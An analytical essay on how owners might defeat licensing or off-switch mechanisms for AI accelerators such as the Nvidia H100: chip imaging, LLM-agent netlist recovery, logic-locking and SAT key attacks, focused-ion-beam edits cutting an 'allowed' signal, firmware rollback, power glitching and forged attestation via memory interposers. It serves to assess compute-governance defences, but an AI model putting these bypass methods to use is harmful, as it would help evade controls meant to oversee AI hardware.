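X-rays pass through a chip, so they can image it in three dimensions without anyone removing layers. No X-ray lens can resolve the smallest features, but a technique called ptychography needs no lens. The operator moves the sample through the beam in tiny overlapping steps, records how it scatters the X-rays at each point, and computes an image from the recordings. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports that the institute reached a resolution of 15 nanometres in 2017 and has since reached 4, which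 is fine enough to show the transistors in a 7-nanometre chip.

The 4-nanometre image covered a sample less than 5 micrometres wide. Imaging left the sample intact, but the researchers had damaged the chip by cutting the sample out with an ion beam. Data collection took 40 hours. A brighter imaging beam could in theory reduce this to one hour, according to Fattaruso's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*. An H100 has room for about 40 million samples of that width. Imaging them all with one instrument would take more than 180,000 years at 40 hours each, or over 4,000 years at one hour each.

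Ptychography is therefore useless for searching a whole accelerator, but it could suit an owner who already knows where to look. The 20-micrometre square from the earlier estimate has the area of about twenty samples, so collecting the data would take about five weeks at the current speed. The Paul Scherrer Institute has also imaged a 16-nanometre chip without cutting out a sample, by scanning it as a flat plate, but at a coarser resolution of 18.9 nanometres.

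These experiments need a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays. Laboratory instruments resolve much less detail. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) describes one that resolves 160-nanometre features, and says that chip makers have no great option for fast, non-destructive in-house imaging below 500 nanometres. Synchrotron scans are getting faster. In *Fast Ptychographic Near-Field Computed Tomography*, Wirtensohn, Flenner and colleagues (2026) rotated the sample continuously instead of in steps and cut the scanning overhead by a factor of 11, although their instrument is meant for biology.

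### AI and the netlist

*A Review of IC Logical Reverse Engineering Techniques* (Xu, Franck and Pagliarini, 2026) traces the field's move from studying netlists by hand to using graph theory and machine learning. Published success rates deserve some caution because, as Semiconductor Engineering reports, Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce the key results of only seven publications in their survey, or 4 per cent.

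Large language models can now do part of the work that occupied Klix's team. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026) presents LOCA, a system that turns an anonymous netlist back into readable code like that written by designers. LOCA cuts the netlist into pieces, each containing all the logic that sets the next value of a group of related registers. Separate AI agents rewrite the pieces as short code, and a checking program accepts a rewrite only if it can prove that the code behaves identically to the original piece. Other agents then combine the rewritten pieces, and the checker proves that the result behaves identically to the whole netlist.

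Efe and colleagues count a recovery as successful if the code is proven equivalent to the netlist and has over 60 per cent fewer basic logic operations. LOCA succeeded at least once on 17 of 21 pairings of a model with a circuit, compared with 6 when the model received the whole netlist at once. With the cheapest model, Claude Haiku 5.5, a run typically cost less than a dollar. The largest circuit recovered was a simplified Intel 80386 processor with 20,794 gates, which an earlier version of LOCA recovered in one of two runs for about $25. The final version recovered circuits of up to 4,909 gates, but failed in all three attempts on a 3,375-gate cipher circuit.

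Assuming four transistors per gate, a licensing circuit of 40,000 transistors would have about 10,000 gates, which is within the range AI systems are beginning to handle. But LOCA started from small, error-free netlists in which the function of every gate was known, so it did not have to read images or find one circuit among billions of transistors. So far, AI has made it much cheaper to understand a small circuit but has not lowered the cost of the physical work.

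Recovering a design without the netlist is harder. *ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could rebuild 18 circuits of 3,700 to 648,400 cells by sending signals to their pins and observing the outputs. Only 15.7 per cent of 648 attempts passed every test, so an owner still gains a lot by opening the chip.

### Obfuscation and camouflaged gates

Designers can make a recovered netlist less useful in several ways. The simplest is to obfuscate the circuit by rearranging it without changing what it does. This needs only ordinary logic, but when Efe and colleagues applied five such methods to three circuits, LOCA still recovered the design in 35 of 39 runs.

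Camouflaged gates disrupt an earlier stage of reverse engineering by making cells with different functions look the same. *Defense-in-Depth* describes how dummy contacts can make a NAND gate and a NOR gate indistinguishable from above. Camouflaged cells make the circuit larger and slower and increase its power use. Versions that rely on unusual doping also require changes to the manufacturing process, so they are not logic-only designs.

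Camouflage works best against an analyst who has only images. Efe and colleagues imitated it by mislabeling the gates in a 43-gate circuit, and simulation still left 379 possible interpretations. The correct one produced the shortest code of those they sampled, but only narrowly. An owner can do better by comparing the candidates with a working chip. Gou and colleagues note that researchers have identified hidden gate functions this way.

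### Logic locking and the attacks on it

Logic locking adds gates to a circuit so that it works correctly only with a secret key. Suppose a designer inserts an XOR gate into a wire carrying the value *w* and connects the gate's other input to a key bit *k*. The gate outputs *w* when *k* is 0 and the opposite of *w* when *k* is 1. An XNOR gate does the reverse, so its key bit must be 1 to pass *w* unchanged. With many such gates, a wrong key makes the circuit produce wrong outputs. Logic locking was originally meant to stop a factory from copying or overproducing a design, since the designer loads the key only after manufacture.

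In 2015 Pramod Subramanyan and colleagues showed how to find the key with a netlist and a working chip. Let *C*(*x*, *k*) be the locked circuit's output for input *x* and key *k*. A program called a SAT solver looks for an input *x* and two keys such that

*C*(*x*, *k*<sub>1</sub>) ≠ *C*(*x*, *k*<sub>2</sub>).

The attacker applies *x* to the working chip, sees the correct output and discards every key that gives a different one. The solver then searches for another input on which two of the remaining keys give different outputs. When it finds none, all the remaining keys make the circuit behave correctly. One test can eliminate a huge number of keys, so the attack often finishes quickly even when trying every key would take far too long.

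Designers responded with locks in which each test eliminates very few keys. But the extra circuitry in some of these locks has distinctive statistical properties, so attackers could find and remove it. *Defense-in-Depth* concluded in 2019 that no single countermeasure withstood all three kinds of attack: those that use a working chip, those that don't, and physical attacks.

Physical attacks are decisive for an AI chip. A locked accelerator needs its key to work, so the owner receives the key with the chip and can try to read it from the antifuses or registers. A designer could instead leave the key off the chip and supply it with each licence. But the gates are fixed, so the correct key never changes, and an owner who reads it once during a licensed session can use it permanently. If all chips of a design share the lock, the key works on every one.

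AI models can sometimes guess the key from the netlist alone. In tests by Efe and colleagues, a GPT model guessed correctly in 69 of 120 replies on six locks with keys of 8 or 16 bits, while Claude models did so in 6 of 150. A real product would use a far stronger key. Efe and colleagues stress that an attacker without a working chip cannot confirm a guess, but the owner of an accelerator has many working chips on which to test one.

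### Secrecy and a design that others must audit

Keeping the design secret adds only to the one-off cost of an attack. If recovering the design cost $20 million (an invented figure), that would be $2,000 per chip across 10,000 chips, or $200 per chip across 100,000. A single leak or theft of the design files would remove this cost. Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have followed Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

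An international treaty would probably force designers to follow it. A government asked to run its data centres on chips with a foreign off-switch will want proof that they contain no hidden means of spying or sabotage, and its own engineers will want to see the design. They would then know where the licensing circuit is and which wires carry its result. Showing the engineers only the licensing circuit would not help much, because they would also have to check how it connects to the rest of the chip, and an attacker needs that same information. A neutral auditor could keep the files confidential, but a state that suspects a backdoor may not trust the auditor.

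Camouflage would also hinder inspectors who image sampled chips to check them against the agreed design, because they need every type of cell to look different. Dorschel and colleagues found that avoiding the five ambiguous pairs in the 28-nanometre library increased a test chip's area by only 0.013 per cent and its power use by 0.022 per cent. A treaty chip should probably avoid such pairs too, even though its owner would also get clearer images to work from.

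Secrecy is more useful for export controls, where the owner has not agreed to anything and the seller does not have to allow an audit. It might delay an attack by months or longer, and the owner would have to repeat much of the work for a new chip design.

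## Rewiring a finished chip with a focused ion beam

An owner who has found the wire that halts an accelerator still has to change it without breaking the rest of the chip. Chip makers routinely do this to their own prototypes with a focused ion beam, and call it circuit editing. Tarnovsky used the same kind of tool to get past the shield on the SLE 66.

### Testing a fix before paying for new masks

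Factories print each layer of a chip through masks, the master patterns for its wires and transistors. If engineers find a mistake in the first chips, they need new masks to correct it. They first make the correction by hand on a few finished chips to check that it works. EAG Laboratories' *Single digit nm Circuit Edit* (2020), an application note from a company that sells this service, puts a new round of manufacturing at $5 million to $10 million and six to eight weeks. Editing a finished chip takes hours and costs hundreds or thousands of dollars. Intel has edited circuits to debug its processors since 1989, according to Tan, Hallstein and colleagues' *Exploring Neon GFIS Nano-Machining Applications in Circuit Edit*.

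If the chip sits face down, the operator opens the package and grinds away most of the silicon on its back. Software lines up the microscope image with the design files, which show where each buried wire runs. The beam knocks atoms out of the surface, and with a suitable gas in the chamber it can also deposit metal or insulator. To reroute a signal, the operator digs a wide trench, opens small windows in its floor, cuts the old wire through one window and lays a strip of metal between others. The chip then goes onto a tester or into a working machine. According to *An Introduction to the FIB (Focused Ion Beam) as a Microchip Circuit Edit Tool* (2025), chips edited for basic corrections work essentially as the revised product will.

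An edit to a licensing circuit could be just as small. One cut might block a stop signal. A designer can make the attack harder at no cost by having the chip run only while it receives an "allowed" signal. The owner would then have to cut the signal wire and also connect it to a power wire.

Akerson (2023) warns beginners in *Fundamentals of Circuit Edit* that even experts do not always succeed, but gives no success rate. A chip maker can tolerate losing a few prototypes. It also has the original design files, and the designer can tell the operator which wires are safe to cut while milling down to the target. The owner of an accelerator would have to work from a recovered layout, and a misplaced wire in that layout could ruin a chip.

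However, the owner only needs to perfect the edit once. EAG Laboratories already offers to copy a proven fix onto hundreds of further chips.

### Beam resolution and the smallest working edit

Manufacturers advertise the resolution of an instrument's images, which is much finer than the smallest edit that leaves a working circuit. Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Semiconductor circuit edit and circuit prototyping* lists image resolutions of 3.5 and 2.5 nanometres for its two gallium instruments. *Focused Ion Beam Circuit Edit*, by Livengood, Tan and colleagues, puts the spot of a gallium beam at under 7 nanometres and suggests that helium and neon beams might reach 1 nanometre or less. The beam also has to land in the right place. Course slides by Baas at the University of California, Davis, quote EAG's specifications as 4 to 5 nanometres for resolution and about 20 nanometres for accuracy.

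The smallest hole a focused ion beam can make is 100 nanometres across, according to EAG Laboratories. On a 5-nanometre-class chip such as the H100, the finest wires repeat roughly every 30 nanometres, so a hole that size would span about three of them.

| Quantity | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Image resolution of Thermo Fisher Scientific's finer gallium instrument | 2.5 nm |
| Accuracy in the EAG specifications that Baas quotes | 20 nm |
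| Spacing of the finest wires on a 5-nanometre-class chip | 30 nm |
| Smallest hole according to EAG Laboratories | 100 nm |

Depth makes this worse because ions have to reach the bottom of the hole and the atoms they knock loose have to get out, which limits how deep a narrow hole can go. EAG's limit is 20 times the width, or 2 micrometres for the smallest hole. A deeper target needs a wider hole, which is more likely to hit something the chip needs. EAG concedes that for most 20- and 28-nanometre designs, no hole is small enough to reach the target directly, so operators have to use special techniques.

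The operator also has to stop at the right layer. The image comes from electrons that the ions knock out of the surface, so the operator cannot look without digging. Greenzweig, Drezner and Raveh (2016), in *Focused Ion Beam Technology Challenges for Circuit Edit*, worked out how quickly this gets harder. Suppose a new manufacturing process shrinks every dimension by a factor *α*. A clear image needs the same number of ions as before in each pixel, but the pixel's area is now *α*² times as large, so the beam digs 1/*α*² times as deep while forming the image. The metal layer is also thinner by the factor *α*. As a fraction of the layer's thickness, the depth lost therefore grows by

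1/*α*³ = 1/0.7³ ≈ 2.9

for the usual *α* of about 0.7. After two generations, the operator uses up more than eight times as large a share of the layer just by looking at it. Better detectors help because they produce a usable image from fewer ions. Copper adds to the difficulty, since its crystal structure makes it hard to remove smoothly.

Ions also damage the material around and beneath the cut. They break up the silicon's crystal structure, and some stay in it, which can change how nearby transistors behave. Lower-energy ions penetrate less but give a poorer image. *Electrical characterization of circuit edit workflow using high and low energy FIB* (2022) describes a compromise in which the operator approaches the transistors with a low-energy beam, covers them with a protective insulator and then switches to a high-energy beam for the edit.

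Heat and mechanical stress matter more on an accelerator than on most prototypes. An H100 can draw 700 watts, and the silicon on the back of the die spreads that heat sideways before it reaches the cooler. Thinning the whole die would make hot spots hotter. Thinning only a small area over the target would affect cooling less, but the owner would still have to fill the pit and restore close contact with the cooler. The die is also bonded to a package whose materials expand by different amounts as they warm. A thinned die bends more easily and is more likely to crack, which would destroy the accelerator before the edit begins, and a warped die is hard to grind evenly.

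### From 14 nanometres to 7

By the 14-nanometre generation, Intel's specialists openly discussed how much longer circuit editing could keep up. *Patterning in an Imperfect World* (Scheffler, Livengood and colleagues, November 2016) addressed the limitations of ion beams at that node and their effects on advanced work. Two days later, Greenzweig and colleagues told another conference that stopping on the right metal layer was "now at the feasibility limit".

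The cause was that circuits had shrunk much faster than beams had improved. Livengood and Tan (2014), in *Circuit Edit Nanomachining Study using Ne+ & He+ Focused Ion Beam*, compared the two over more than twenty years. The smallest features had shrunk from 500 nanometres to 14, a factor of about 36, while gallium beams had improved about sixfold. Relative to the smallest features, the beam had therefore become about six times coarser. Smaller processes also leave less room for holes and new connections. *Circuit Edit Geometric Trends* measured this room using layout data from four processes, from 180 down to 28 nanometres.

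Intel looked for other ions. Helium can produce images with a resolution below half a nanometre, and researchers have used it to carve structures smaller than 10 nanometres, but only in gold, graphene and other thin films, which are easier to work on than a live chip. Helium ions are so light that they remove material slowly and travel far into the silicon. Neon ions are heavier and remove material faster. Tan and colleagues used neon to cut through the back of a 22-nanometre chip and stop on the transistors' gates and fins, the thin upright strips of silicon that carry the current. They also reported that both gases have limitations for this work.

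Caesium was another candidate. Lasers cool the atoms almost to a standstill before the instrument ionises them, which makes the ions easier to focus on a small spot. Hallstein, Livengood and colleagues (2018) presented proof-of-concept edits on Intel's 10-nanometre process, with preliminary electrical tests, in *Focused Cs Ion Beam-Induced Deposition and Gas Assisted Etch Characterization Results*. Greenzweig, Livengood and colleagues described the first successful caesium edits, made on 10-nanometre processors, in *Cs Ion Coldbeam Suitability for Circuit Edit and Additional Nanomachining Applications*. They also wrote that circuit editing had been losing critical capability on Intel's 10- and 7-nanometre processes. Intel's 10-nanometre process is about as dense as TSMC's 7-nanometre process.

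Chips with fin-shaped transistors can still work after large edits. *FinFET Transistor Output Drive Performance Modification by Focused Ion Beam (FIB) Chip Circuit Editing* (2020) describes trimming away half of a driver, a circuit that pushes a signal onto a wire, from the underside of 12-nanometre chips. The driver was too strong, which caused a timing fault. The edit removed the fault, and the new timing matched the engineers' model.

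EAG Laboratories reported in the same year that it had successfully edited 7-nanometre chips for customers in the research and development phase, but it gave no success rate. It said an edit is possible on any process as long as the operator can find a spot with enough clearance. A beam that makes 100-nanometre holes can therefore be useful on a chip with much finer wires. This also weakens Petrie's argument that gallium beams cannot resolve the smallest features of AI chips, because an operator may not have to touch them.

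Thermo Fisher Scientific markets its newer instrument for "sub 7nm" chips, but there are apparently no published results below 7 nanometres. One of the company's webinars presents the product line as suitable for the newest transistors, called gate-all-around, which leave even less room to work. Conference programmes offer little more evidence. The session in ASM International's *FIB Circuit Analysis & Edit* (2025) had one talk, about editing connections in the package rather than on the die.

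The published record stops one generation short of the H100, but this is only weak evidence that such edits fail on newer chips, since chip makers and governments have little reason to publish them. The American intelligence research agency IARPA set up a programme to develop circuit-editing and analysis tools for chips at 22 nanometres and below, so that the government's abilities would keep up with the industry's. Another state could do the same. A skilled laboratory could probably edit an H100 at a favourable spot, but not at any spot it liked.

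### Where the signal runs

The attack then depends on whether the licensing circuit has such a spot. A licensing signal that crosses the chip goes up to wider wires in the upper layers, passes through repeaters that strengthen it, and comes back down. The owner can attack it anywhere along this route. The signal changes only when a licence starts or runs out, so it can tolerate a poor connection that would ruin a fast data signal.

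Akerson's article notes that editing is easier if the designers planned for it, and a security designer can instead plan to make it harder. They can keep the signal's wiring short, run it only through the finest and most crowded layers, and place wires the chip needs above and below it. They could also run the kind of layout analysis in *Circuit Edit Geometric Trends* to look for places with enough clearance for an edit, then fill them. These measures use only ordinary wiring, so they count as logic-only, but they take up space that the rest of the accelerator could use.

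The designer can also have several copies of the circuit halt different parts of the chip, so that the owner has to edit every copy successfully. If each edit succeeds 95 per cent of the time and failures are independent, all of ten edits succeed only about 60 per cent of the time.

### Chips with power wiring on the back

Most edits on face-down chips go through the back because that route to the transistors avoids more than a dozen layers of wiring. Backside power delivery fills that route with metal. Electronics360's *Debugging backside power delivery* (2025) reports that the metal blocks infrared light and makes ion-beam edits harder. In 2023, failure-analysis specialists expected this to be the hardest problem circuit editing had yet faced, and thought operators would need new ways to reach the wiring next to the transistors.

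The owner would have to find the target without seeing it and cut through wires that supply the circuits nearby. A power network has many parallel paths, so it would probably still work with a small hole, but a larger one could leave the surrounding transistors without enough power. The hole would also interrupt the path that carries heat out of the chip. Going in from the front would not be easy either, because the owner would first have to detach the die from its package and later reconnect thousands of solder bumps.

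Instrument makers are working on ways to edit chips through backside power wiring. In its webinar, Thermo Fisher Scientific also offers its instruments for chips with buried power rails, a related design with power wires beneath the transistors, but it gives no results. Nobody seems to have published an edit through backside power wiring that left a large processor working. The H100 has no backside power wiring.

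### The dispute over an H100

In an online discussion of off-switches for AI chips, Jonathan H of TamperSec, a company that sells tamper-resistant enclosures, estimated that modifying a chip's logic would probably cost less than $1,000. He said that renting an ion-beam instrument costs $100 to $350 an hour, depending on the university. He estimated that preparing a single chip would take about a day and the edit less than an hour. He suggested attacking from the back of the chip, but acknowledged that backside power delivery might make this harder within two to six years.

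If the estimate is right, a state could easily afford the work. Editing 10,000 chips would cost under $10 million. If each edit took an hour, twenty instruments running day and night would finish in three weeks. A hundred technicians could prepare the chips in a hundred working days, or sooner if they prepared several at a time. Even if each edit took ten hours at $350 an hour, instrument time would cost $35 million.

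However, parts of the estimate do not apply to an H100. The day of preparation comes from IOActive's work on the 40-nanometre RP2350. The team was reading antifuses, so it could polish away wiring that an edited chip would need. An accelerator would have to survive preparation, and nobody has published how long that takes. Labour might also push the price above $1,000. One university charges $165 an hour for a member of staff to run the instrument, so an eight-hour day of preparation at that rate would cost $1,320.

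The discussion also described the H100 as a 3-nanometre chip, but TSMC makes it on a 5-nanometre-class process, whose slightly larger features favour the attacker. Jonathan H wrote that gallium beams can make edits down to about 7 nanometres and helium beams down to 1 or 2. Those figures match the size of the beam's spot. The smallest working edit is many times larger, which makes the attack harder than those figures suggest.

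Other participants thought editing chips in bulk was hopeless. One argued that a licence check takes up so little of an accelerator that the designer could spread many copies across it. An attacker would then have to alter fine wires deep inside the chip at many points without damaging the layers above, which would be "completely infeasible" for 10,000 or more chips. The participant said they were reasoning from general principles, not specific knowledge of the techniques. Another reported that engineers who had worked at Apple and Intel thought changing a chip's logic was so hard that even a state would look for another way in. Neither participant gave costs or success rates.

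The two sides are largely pricing different jobs. Jonathan H's figure is for one edit, which would be enough only if the chip has a single "allowed" wire or something close to it. The objection is based on a chip with checks spread all over it, and the cost of editing thousands of separate circuits needs its own calculation. The worry about the layers above does not apply to an attacker working from the back of an H100.

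The price is believable as the cost of repeating a single edit that already works. EAG's figure of "hundreds or thousands of dollars" for a similar process is in the same range. But both companies benefit if people believe editing is cheap, because TamperSec's enclosures compete with protection built only in logic and EAG sells edits. Neither price includes recovering the design, developing the edit or replacing the chips that break.

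Those broken chips probably matter more than the laboratory's bill. Using the earlier formula with *c* = $1,000 for an edit and *V* = $30,000 for a chip (still an invented value), breakage costs more than the laboratory work whenever

*V*(1 − *p*) > *c*, or *p* < 1 − *c*/*V* ≈ 97 per cent.

If 90 per cent of edits succeed, each unlocked chip costs about $1,100 in laboratory work and $3,300 in broken chips. If half succeed, the figures are $2,000 and $30,000. Nobody has published a success rate for edits on a chip of the H100's generation, so the true cost could fall outside this range.

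The formula also assumes that a broken chip was worth something to its owner. A state that can still get licences loses a usable accelerator with every failed edit. If the authority has already stopped granting it licences, its locked chips are useless, and it might accept losing half of them to get the other half running. A low success rate would then limit how many working accelerators the state gets, but would not deter it from trying.

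### Running for months

Training a large AI model can keep accelerators under heavy load for months. There appears to be no public report of anyone editing a leading-edge accelerator and putting it into service, let alone running it for that long.

The closest evidence comes from prototypes. EAG's customers give edited chips to their own test and qualification teams and show them to buyers, and the 2025 tutorial mentions edited modules in system use. Such chips clearly work for more than a few minutes. But their makers need them only until the corrected version arrives from the factory, weeks or months later, and don't publish how often the edited chips fail.

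Some failures are likely, partly because the metal that an ion beam deposits is far from pure. In one test of a caesium beam, Greenzweig, Livengood and colleagues found that a deposit meant to be tungsten was 75 per cent carbon, although they had not yet optimised the process. Carbon raises the resistance of the new connection. Each time the chip heats and cools, the repair and the silicon around it expand and contract by different amounts, which can open a crack. Damaged transistors may also drift as they age.

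A licensing edit is less demanding than most, though. The new connection would carry a steady signal and almost no current, so even a poor conductor might work. The weakened silicon and disturbed cooling are more serious because they could affect the rest of the accelerator. A chip that fails outright is easy to replace, but one that sometimes miscalculates can spoil work across a whole cluster before anyone notices.

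A state could measure all this itself by editing a hundred chips, running them at full load for three months and counting how many survive, at a cost of a few million dollars in hardware. It would not have to publish the result, so the designers of a licensing scheme may never learn whether the edit works.

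## Firmware licensing on the Nvidia H100

The H100 has no licensing circuit to edit. Licensing on accelerators that owners already have would have to run in firmware, and much of what firmware depends on is on the circuit board around the processor, where an owner can reach it with a soldering iron.

Petrie's 2024 proposal is a detailed design for introducing firmware licensing quickly. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. The system could be in use within a year, compared with two to four years for new hardware. He thought the work was probably simpler than the limit on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because a licence check doesn't have to distinguish between kinds of computing. CNAS also proposed firmware licences as a first stage, for chips exported to places with a high risk of smuggling.

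### What the H100 already has

The design reuses features that chip makers built for other purposes. Before the chip runs any firmware, secure boot checks that the manufacturer has signed it. Rollback protection stores a minimum version number that can only increase, and rejects older firmware. In attestation, the chip signs a report of its own state, such as its firmware version, with a private key that no other chip has. The manufacturer keeps a list of the matching public keys, so an outsider can tell which chip signed the report.

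Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, studied the H100 for the same purpose. Their report, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024), proposed cutting the chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence expires. According to Ansari, Kulp and colleagues found that the H100 already has secure boot, attestation, keys fused into the chip at manufacture, and counters that track its arithmetic operations and data traffic. Ansari cautions that the counters are a weak basis for governance because they are for debugging and firmware can access them.

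In Petrie's design, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware file, and the manufacturer's signature protects the whole file. The manufacturer's signing key is therefore as powerful as the regulator's, because whoever holds it can sign firmware with a different public key or no licence check at all. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence, so that a single leaked key would not be enough to forge a licence, but this does not help if one company can still sign firmware alone. Petrie warns that an attacker might steal the company's key or get an employee to insert a backdoor. A government with legal power over the company could also demand signed, modified firmware for its own chips.

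### Old firmware and old licences

Firmware that Nvidia released before it introduced licensing would still have a genuine signature, so an owner could reinstall it unless the chip's minimum version number has gone up. On new chips, the factory can raise the number before sale. On chips already sold, the owner has to install the update and raise the number, and the regulator then has to ask for an attestation report as proof. Petrie was not sure whether current reports include this number.

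The licensing scheme doesn't cover owners who never install the update. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of future chip purchases or of the warranty, but neither condition would matter much to someone who bought the chips from a smuggler.

A flaw in any later release causes a similar problem, because an owner can keep running the flawed version indefinitely as long as it is above the minimum version. The regulator could withhold licences until the owner updates, but an owner who has used the flaw to disable the licence check no longer needs licences.

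Petrie proposes recording used licences in spare eFuses, and the number of spare eFuses limits how quickly the regulator can cut off a chip. Suppose there are 50, and each licence uses one. For the chip to last five years, each licence would have to run for more than five weeks, so a chip that the regulator had cut off could keep working for that long. Every restart would also use up an eFuse, because the chip loses the rest of its licensed allowance when it shuts down. An owner who restarted the chip once a month would run out of eFuses in just over four years.

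In Petrie's alternative, the chip requests a licence with a nonce at every start-up. This requires no permanent record, but the regulator must answer each request.

An owner might also save up licences in case the regulator stops issuing them, so Petrie suggests that the regulator ask for attested proof that the chip has used its earlier licences.

### What an owner can reach on the board

Petrie quotes Nvidia's product brief for the H100 NVL, a version of the H100 graphics processing unit (GPU). The brief describes a security device, the CEC, which authenticates the firmware "before permitting the GPU to boot from its ROM", the memory that holds the firmware. The CEC is a separate chip on the circuit board.

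| Part | Where it sits | What an owner could try without opening the processor die |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware ROM | Separate chip on the board | Rewrite it, though altered firmware should fail the signature check |
| CEC | Separate chip on the board | Replace it or tamper with its connections |
| Signature checks | CEC and processor die | Glitch the power supply during a check, or exploit a software flaw |
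| Regulator's public key | Firmware file | Read it, which gains nothing, or replace it after defeating the firmware check |
| Record of used licences | eFuses or external flash | Restore old flash contents, or disturb the power that writes the eFuses |
| Usage meter | Processor die, with a reference clock on the board | Disturb the clock or the power supply |

The CEC is probably the most exposed component. According to the brief, it handles both authentication and rollback protection, so the minimum version number may be stored there and not in the processor. If so, an owner might be able to replace the CEC with a new one that has never recorded an update. An owner could also try to give the CEC genuine firmware to check and then give the processor different firmware to run. Similar attacks have worked on other devices. Hackers tapped the connection between the two chips on Sky's cards,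 and Courdesses used a laser to make the RP2350 check one program and run another.

None of this will work if the processor rechecks the firmware using the keys fused into its die. Petrie notes that public documentation of AI chip security is quite limited, and it is unclear how the H100 divides the checking between the two chips.

A second check on the die would still leave the power supply exposed, because the voltage regulators are on the board. Muench's glitch made the RP2350 skip an instruction and run unsigned software. The H100 is far larger and draws much more power, which may make a precise glitch harder, but size alone is not a reliable defence. *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, an earlier paper, describes similar attacks on the security features of AMD's server processors.

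The clock may be less useful to an attacker. If the meter counts cycles of the clock that drives the arithmetic, slowing that clock slows the work by the same amount. If the meter uses a separate clock, an owner could slow only the meter's clock, so Petrie suggests comparing several clocks to detect tampering.

Firmware signature checks can also fail without a physical attack. In February 2025, Google disclosed that AMD processors used an insecure hash function to check signatures on microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions, so an attacker could load malicious microcode. A similar mistake in an accelerator's firmware check would be a class break, since every chip of that design would accept the same unsigned file.

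Ansari quotes Kulp and colleagues at RAND as finding that these features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Nvidia designed them for cloud computing, where many customers share machines and the operator guards the building. Kulp and colleagues wanted more research into keeping governance mechanisms secure when an adversary has the chip. CNAS suggested a public prize for finding flaws in the security of current AI chips. Raspberry Pi's contest drew four successful attacks on the RP2350 within about five months. A contest for the H100 might provide missing evidence, as there appears to be no published physical attack that defeats its secure boot.

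### What it costs to attack a server processor

The best recent evidence of what physical attacks cost comes from the Intel and AMD processors that sit beside AI accelerators in a server. These processors can run programs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area meant to be unreadable even by the server's administrator. The processor encrypts the TEE's data in memory and uses attestation to show a remote customer that the program is protected.

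In September and October 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks on these environments: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit that fits between a memory module and its slot. WireTap and TEE.fail record the encrypted data passing through it. Battering RAM interferes with memory addresses so that two of them lead to the same location, a technique that the bibliography of *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) lists as "dynamic memory aliasing".

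An earlier research team had estimated the cost of this kind of equipment at about $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report building theirs for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They used an outdated logic analyser, which records digital signals. The price excludes the researchers' labour, but it is still a reason to be wary of cost estimates from people who have not tried to build the equipment cheaply.

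The attack works because server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. When the processor signs an attestation report, it picks a new secret number *k* and uses it in a lengthy multiplication. To save time, it prepares a table of intermediate results and looks up an entry for every few bits of *k*. Chuang and colleagues matched the encrypted values they recorded to entries in the table, which revealed *k* a few bits at a time.

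The signature contains two public numbers, *r* and *s*, which satisfy

*s* = (*z* + *rd*)/*k* (mod *n*),

where *z* is a hash of the message, *d* is the private key and *n* is a public constant. Anyone who knows *k* can therefore calculate the private key:

*d* = (*sk* − *z*)/*r* (mod *n*).

The team needed only one signature. The interposer could monitor only one of at least 16 memory channels, so the team also changed the operating system to put the relevant data on that channel. An outsider would have to break into the server to make that change, but an owner already controls its software.

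Chuang and colleagues took an Intel processor with fully up-to-date security and extracted the key that certifies its attestation keys. They could then use any computer to sign false reports that passed Intel's checks. They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs as a program) on AMD's newest server processors. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, gives attack times of about 15 minutes for TEE.fail and under 45 minutes for WireTap.

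### Borrowed reports from Nvidia GPUs

TEE.fail also undermined Nvidia's Confidential Computing, which extends this kind of protection to the H100 and later accelerators. The researchers did not extract a key from a GPU, and did not need to own one. Goodin (2025) explains in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that Nvidia's attestation reports are not tied to the virtual machine using the GPU. The researchers could therefore borrow a genuine report from a GPU in another computer, combine it with a forged Intel report, and convince a customer that an unprotected program was running inside a protected GPU.

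The same interposer could not monitor an H100's memory, because that memory is inside the package rather than in a slot on the board. It also would not unlock an H100 under Petrie's design, because the licence check uses no secret key. The attack matters more for the reports a regulator would rely on. A borrowed report carries the signature of the GPU that made it, so a regulator who checks each signature against Nvidia's list would notice that the wrong chip had signed. But a report from the right chip doesn't prove what the server around it is doing. If a usage scheme relied on a description of the work from the server's processor, an owner with a forged Intel report could supply a false one.

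### The vendors' response

Intel, AMD and Nvidia all exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise for their trusted execution environments. In its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirmed that the three attacks together affect its server processors from the third Xeon generation to Xeon 6, and repeated that such attacks are out of scope. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot fix the memory encryption on existing processors with a microcode update. AMD planned no firmware update either, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

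Intel told Goodin that full protection would significantly raise the cost of owning the machines. The stronger encryption in Intel's early TEEs covered at most 256 megabytes, while a server may need to protect terabytes. Nvidia said that physical controls, along with protections such as Intel's, reduce the risk to its GPUs. HD Moore, founder of the security company RunZero, was surprised that Intel and AMD would rule out physical access, which he called "the entire point".

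Newer responses mostly concern where a processor is. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services are adding location checks or accepting only listed processors known to be in secure buildings. Intel has published an optional scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement, that lets a data centre operator sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. According to the Ritual employee's review, the tools for this scheme have not shipped.

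These measures may work well for a customer who trusts the data centre but not strangers on the internet. They give a regulator much less assurance, because the operator who signs the statement is the party under suspicion. The regulator would need its own inspectors, or someone else it trusts, to confirm where the processor is and that nobody has tampered with it.

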